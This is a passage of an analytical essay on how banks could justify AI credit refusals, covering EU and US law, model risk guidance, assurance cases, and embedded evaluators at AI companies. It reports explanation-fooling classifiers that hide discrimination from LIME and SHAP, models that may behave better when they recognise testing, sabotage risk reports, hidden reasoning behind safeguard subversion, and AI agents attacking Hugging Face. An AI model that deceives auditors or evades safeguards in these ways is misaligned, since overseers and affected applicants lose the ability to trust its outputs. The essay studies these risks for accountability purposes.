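The smallest change that would have led to approval is in the second row, so the bank would write, "You would have received the loan if you had one default on file instead of two." If one of those defaults belongs to another customer with the same name, the applicant learns from this sentence that correcting the error would by itself have reversed the refusal.

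If both defaults are hers, she can't undo them, so the third row would help her more even though the change is larger. But making that change doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank may retrain its network before she gets a better job, and the new threshold may be £27,000.

The sentence gives her good reason to believe something about the network, but not about who repays. A network that had learned nonsense would also have counterfactuals, and they would describe it just as accurately.

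The bank also chooses which counterfactual to send. Suppose she applied through the broker whose name the network uses as a shortcut. It might then be equally true that she would have received the loan if she had applied to the bank directly, and telling her so would expose the bank's mistake. But the bank can send her only the sentence about defaults without saying anything false.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

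To work out any of those scores after the decision, the bank needs her original data and the network exactly as it was. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes record-keeping duties, but these may not guarantee that the bank has both. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

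| Article | Who is responsible | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions covering its accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to over-reliance, and overriding or stopping it |
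| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, keep the logs under its control for at least six months on similar terms, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | Give an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

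Article 12 is about events, and a log of events can be much thinner than a trace. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, does the article list minimum contents, including the times of use and the input that produced a match. A credit system might satisfy it with a time, a model version and a list of error warnings. Nobody could rerun a refusal from that. (Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so their retention periods may be longer than six months.)

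Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. A bank therefore remains covered even if a loan officer sometimes overrules the network. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the judgment in CK's case remains the main authority on fully automated refusals.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments.

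Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change when it applies. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still holds, so people have formally had this right since then.

The right in Article 86 may have little practical effect until the end of 2027. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with others. A bank could argue that its network isn't legally high-risk yet, but an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in an annex, which already includes credit scoring.

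The transitional rule is worse for her. For high-risk systems already in service when the postponed chapter starts to apply, the Act binds operators only if they significantly change the design afterwards. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86, so a bank that installs its network in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act. The exception is systems for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

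The GDPR doesn't depend on any of these dates. The European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package in November 2025. The proposal would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Lenders could then argue that this covers applicants who want the information for a dispute over a loan. The regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 made none of these changes.

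### Principal reasons under American law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it. The regulation's current notice rules, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your score was 0.8 and our limit is 0.5" would be unlawful as the only reason.

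The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, much as the European judgment does. The lender can't leave out a principal factor. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice must say so, even if she doesn't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

But the notice can give very little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

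Lenders have some freedom in picking the reasons. The commentary accepts two methods for systems that give points for each factor. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other compares her with all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50:

| | Income | Payment history | Job stability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of those who just passed | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
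| Average of all applicants | 35 | 27 | 18 | 80 |

The applicant falls furthest short on payment history when compared with applicants who just passed (15 points, against 5 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 22 for payment history). The lender can list both reasons with little loss when there are only three factors, but if there were thirty, the choice of comparison could determine which ones it lists.

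A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with an attribution method such as SHAP, whose results depend on how it is set up. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but similarity is hard to test when the network has no factor scores.

The CFPB tried to close this gap. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal. If a lender cut a customer's credit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

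The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The bureau said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

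The withdrawal didn't change what lenders must do, since the circulars interpreted a regulation that is still in force. A lender that sends false reasons still breaks it. An article by the National Consumer Law Center, updated that month, counts 67 withdrawn documents in all and explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC 2025). The bureau is now less likely to act, so a lender that sends a vague notice has more to fear from a private lawsuit or another regulator than from it.

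### Evidence about the whole model

Bank supervisors are less concerned with why one applicant was approved or denied than with whether the model works, so their guidance is the closest thing in American banking to a requirement for evidence of reliability.

The standard document was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends that banks check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happens, and keep monitoring it as customers and conditions change. It also recommends that independent experts with enough standing to force changes challenge the model. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance suggests measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others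 as more practical checks. Banks should also validate models they buy from vendors, even though they may never see the code or the data.

A bank that did all this would have a fair chance of noticing that its network relied on the broker's name. Monitoring might show that the broker's customers had changed, and comparing scores with outcomes, at least for the applicants it accepted, would show that the network had become overconfident. Evidence like this bears directly on whether a refusal was reasonable, but the bank produces it for itself and its supervisors and doesn't have to show it to the applicant.

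The guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. So it covers the bank's credit network but not a language model that reads the same file and writes a recommendation, although the language model is harder to validate. The bank's general risk controls are supposed to cover the language model instead. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. It also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

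### Real reasons or plausible stories?

People disagree about whether legal duties to give reasons produce true ones. Defenders of these duties can point to CK. The refusal she received contradicted her good credit score, and she could pursue the contradiction because the law entitled her to more than a bare "no". An applicant can also compare a specific reason with her own records.

The better argument for these duties is that a lender that must state its actual reasons for refusing someone has a motive to choose a model that supplies them. With an additive model, the lender can read the reasons directly from the calculation, so they are necessarily the real ones. Such models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on credit files, so the duties might achieve a good deal with little loss of accuracy.

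Critics reply that a lender with an opaque model both writes the reasons and holds the only means of checking them. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex on real people's files but switched to a harmless rule on the artificially altered files that LIME and SHAP feed to a model. Because both tools learn from those altered files, they could attribute the discriminatory decisions to harmless factors. Even without such elaborate deception, a lender can try several explanation methods and adopt the one that gives the most respectable reasons, or have a language model draft a notice that sounds right.

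Most applicants will not investigate either. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people rights to information that they lack the time and expertise to use. An applicant whose notice lists "recent defaults" and "income" has no way to tell whether those reasons are true or merely plausible.

One reply is that human loan officers have always been able to do the same. The American commentary requires their reasons to relate to what they actually reviewed, which is hard to check. This is true, but it excuses too much, because a network can be tested in a way that an officer can't. If the notice gives her defaults as the principal reason, an examiner can delete them from the file and run the network again. If the score stays at 0.8, the notice is probably false. (Another factor could be making up for the missing defaults, so the examiner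 should also try changing several facts together.)

The critics therefore seem right about opaque models whose notices nobody tests, though the defenders seem right about readable models. A duty to give true reasons for an opaque model's decisions works only to the extent that somebody can detect false ones. The examiner's test takes minutes if the bank has kept the applicant's data and the exact network. American lenders must generally keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months, but it is far from clear that this information includes the network's weights.

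## Which policies would make a record count as a justification?

Suppose the bank does keep the weights, along with the applicant's file, a sealed log and a test report on 10,000 past borrowers. Its lawyers won't release any of this, and the official who signs the refusal letters has never looked at it. The bank has good evidence about its network, but nobody has to use it to answer the applicant. The evidence justifies the refusal to her only if somebody must produce it when she asks and reverse the decision if it is too weak.

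Existing laws require lenders to give reasons and keep some logs. A policy that made these records count as justifications would have to settle five matters, and a lawmaker could easily write a rule on each that has no effect.

| Choice | A rule that changes little | A rule that makes the bank answerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to record, and for how long | A log of events, for a few months | The input, exact network and output for every decision, until the time for a challenge has passed |
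| Who may inspect or replay it | The bank's own staff | An examiner the bank doesn't choose |
| What evidence the stakes require | One accuracy figure for every use | More evidence where mistakes do more harm |
| Who must defend the output | The vendor, or nobody in particular | A named official at the bank who can stop using the network |
| How the applicant can contest it | A complaints address | A review with a deadline, which the bank loses if it can't produce the record |

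If a loan applicant has to prove that the bank was wrong to refuse her, a bank that deletes its records is safer than one that keeps them carefully, because she will find nothing to use against it. A better rule would make the bank withdraw any refusal it can't reproduce and decide again without the network. She might still not get the loan, but the bank would no longer gain by deleting its records.

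The bank also needs to keep its old scores until it knows how the loans turned out. This takes five years for a five-year loan, though the bank can remove the names from the scores long before then. Limited storage hardly justifies keeping less, since a network with ten million weights takes up about 40 megabytes, and one copy is enough for all the decisions the bank based on that version.

Even perfect records may not cover every decision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of AI follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The paper is concerned with treaties on the largest AI systems, but a bank could also evade checks on its declared uses by using a second, unrecorded model to choose whom it invites to apply. An examiner can compare the number of refusal letters with the number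 of records, but this would miss the people who were never invited, because they receive no letter.

For the standard of evidence, a rough calculation helps. Let *q* be the chance that a review uncovers a wrong refusal, *H* the harm that refusal does and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if *qH* is greater than *c*. If a review costs £40 and a wrong refusal costs the applicant £2,000, the bank should review any group of refusals in which more than 2 per cent are likely to be wrong. If the decision is whether to keep someone in prison, *H* is so large that somebody should review every case. (A policy may also want a minimum that doesn't depend on prices, since some wrongs are hard to put a price on.)

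The policy also has to specify which claim the evidence supports. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it, so the only available audit is a procedural one that checks whether the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. A regulator who checked only this would approve a wrong output as long as it was reproducible. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can verify that a model stays below some limit on a risk test, showing that the limit deals with the danger takes a separate analysis.

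### Assurance cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make this kind of argument in a format called an assurance case (or a safety case, when the claim is about safety). The writer starts with a top claim, such as "this reactor is safe enough to run", and splits it into sub-claims that would together establish it. She attaches evidence to each sub-claim and lists rebuttals, which are reasons the evidence might not be good enough. She has to answer each rebuttal or admit that it stands.

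The format makes it harder to pass off one kind of evidence as another. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI similarly asks evaluators to specify which claim a test was designed to support. An error rate of 6 per cent supports a claim about the average past borrower, but applying that claim to the woman with two defaults requires further argument.

The top claim in a small case for the credit network might be that *the bank is justified in refusing this applicant because of her score of 0.8*. The figures in the table are invented.

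| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The score is about her and came from the approved network | She and the credit bureau have confirmed the file, and a replay matches the sealed record | The bureau may have merged two people's files | Strong, because she has seen the file |
| 2. People like her usually default | 78 of 100 similar past borrowers did | The bank lent to those 100, so they may not be typical | Weakest |
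| 3. The score doesn't depend on a shortcut | Changing the broker's name leaves it at 0.8, and a search of the network's circuits found nothing | A search can easily miss a shortcut | Moderate |
| 4. A high risk of default is a fair reason to refuse her | The bank loses more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan | Her postcode may stand in for her ethnicity | Unknown until the bank compares groups |
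| 5. If the refusal is wrong, somebody will find out | An official reviewed 400 appeals last year and reversed 30 refusals | Most people never appeal | Moderate |

The sample for the second sub-claim is big enough to support a refusal, though not a score of exactly 0.8. The margin for a group of 100 is 13.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 92 per cent, all of which is above the bank's threshold of 50 per cent.

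The main problem is that those 100 people got loans despite their earlier defaults. If loan officers made exceptions for them because they had savings, people without savings probably default even more often, and the refusal is safe. If they came through a broker who overstated their incomes, an honest applicant with the same file may be a much better risk. The bank can't tell which from its test score. It would have to find out why it made those loans, or lend to some people it would normally refuse.

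The official reversed 7.5 per cent of the refusals she reviewed on appeal, well above the 2 per cent at which a £40 review pays for itself. People with good grounds are more likely to appeal, so the rate among those who didn't appeal is probably lower, but the bank could measure it by reviewing a random sample of their refusals.

A chain of sub-claims is usually less certain than any one of them. If the bank is 95 per cent sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). Without assuming independence, it can still be at least 75 per cent sure, because the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the five separate chances. To guarantee 95 per cent for the top claim on that basis, it would need to be 99 per cent sure of each sub-claim.

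These numbers are imprecise judgements, but they help the bank decide where to spend money. Suppose it is only 70 per cent sure of the second sub-claim and 95 per cent sure of each of the others. Its confidence in the whole claim is then 57 per cent. Improving its records until it is certain of the first sub-claim would raise this to 60 per cent. Gathering enough evidence about people like the applicant to be 85 per cent sure of the second sub-claim would instead raise it to 69 per cent.

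### What happened when AI companies tried it

AI companies have begun to write such arguments about their own models, mostly about the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR (2025) reviewed it. METR first asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected the argument to depend on. It also read a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. This is a sensible way to look for flaws in an argument, but METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

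METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the top claim, that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, but it found several sub-claims weak without further analysis. The model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, but that evidence would not have been available to anyone who had to decide before the release.

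OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further in principle by proposing that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

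Two months later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, test four claims of the kind a safety case would need. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without showing it in its written reasoning, months without an observed attempt would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't tried.

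### Outsiders inside the companies

An outsider can't assess claims about training from the finished model alone. In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Since the autumn, two companies have let evaluators work inside their organizations.

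| Who | What they can see | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have employee-like access, including internal tools | Their own conclusions, with redactions where Anthropic requires them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, using what employees said only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
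| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected tests | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models in training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

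Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the METR team works on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the team publishes.

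The first big result came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of it.

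Letting an outside reviewer read the private version of a record is still useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, with a true figure above two still plausible. Nobody outside the company could have pointed out the difference without reading both versions. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

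SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. The reviews count against the suspicion that METR simply agrees with the company, but they don't resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes a disagreement.

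OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, and the assessors have described them openly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rejects the description "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report what it asked for and didn't get, and the unredacted findings go to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers all four assessors.

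In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

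Under deadlines set by the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these controls include checks that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

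All of this is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the September accord behind these dates a self-regulatory framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments Stan lists specifies what an auditor may see or publish, so a company could hire one on time and show it very little.

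A government inspector would have firmer authority but might not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI standards centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of these arrangements would help the refused applicant, because the assessors examine whole models and training runs, and she cannot bring them her case.

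### Is this a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparency from algorithms often ask for more than they ask of one another. A judge can't report what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may be a tidy reconstruction. We accept them anyway because we expect an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, not of neurons. If we accept such reasons from a judge, it seems unfair to reject an equally accurate network because nobody can follow its weights.

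They are right that a complete account of a network's mechanism is too much to ask, but the five choices above require only that somebody answer for the output, as we already expect when a person makes a decision. A manager can question, retrain or dismiss a loan officer. Nobody can do this to a network, so the official who answers for it, as part of the moral "wrapper" that Smart and colleagues want, needs records and tests to be able to give any answer.

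Scale also matters. An officer who handles 500 applications a year and wrongly refuses 2 per cent makes ten mistakes. A network with the same error rate and 500,000 applicants makes 10,000, and if they come from one fault, they affect the same kind of people every time. Other lenders may refuse those people too. If five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten, and do so independently, all five will refuse only one in 100,000. If they all use the same network, they will all refuse the same one in ten.

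But the reply from scale also applies to written manuals, since a bank that makes 1,000 officers follow one manual can repeat a mistake just as often as a network can. The stricter duties should therefore depend on how many people one rule affects, regardless of whether the rule is in a network or a manual. That would remove the double standard, partly by asking more of the people who write manuals.

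### Secrets, costs and paperwork

Keeping records also creates risks. Thieves could steal a bank's loan files, and an examiner could pass its methods to a competitor. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. The bank can reduce some of these risks by having the examiner replay a decision on its premises and leave with only the result, and by encrypting old files so that opening one requires both its own key and an ombudsman's.

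The fourth sub-claim creates a harder conflict, because testing whether the network treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which many would rather not tell a bank. An outside body could hold that information and return only the comparison, but people would have to trust that body. For trade secrets, METR's experience suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to let a company redact evidence but never the conclusion or the fact that it redacted something important.

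The cost objection is partly correct. A £200,000 audit costs a lender with 500,000 applicants 40 pence each and a lender with 2,000 applicants £100 each. The audit is easily worth the money for the large lender. If it has even a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault behind those 10,000 wrong refusals, and each refusal costs an applicant £2,000, the expected benefit is £2 million. The small lender can avoid much of the expense by using a readable model, whose shortcuts are easier to spot. If it buys a network instead, the vendor could write the parts of the case that are the same for every customer, but the lender would still need its own evidence about its applicants. Few lenders would need to pay for fully reproducible training, which is slow and mainly helps show where the weights came from.

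The most serious objection is that people will write the safety case and stop looking for faults. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated it as a box-ticking exercise, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway. METR also drew some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 from uneventful use, but it had looked for weaknesses first and disclosed how much it was relying on the model's record.

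A regulator can test whether a bank's reviewers are really checking by slipping ten known faults into the material they receive, such as a file with another customer's defaults or a network trained to rely on the broker's name. Reviewers who catch half of such faults would miss all ten less than once in a thousand such tests. If the reviewers miss all ten, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they catch fewer than 26 per cent of such faults, and it should give their signatures on the bank's real cases very little weight.
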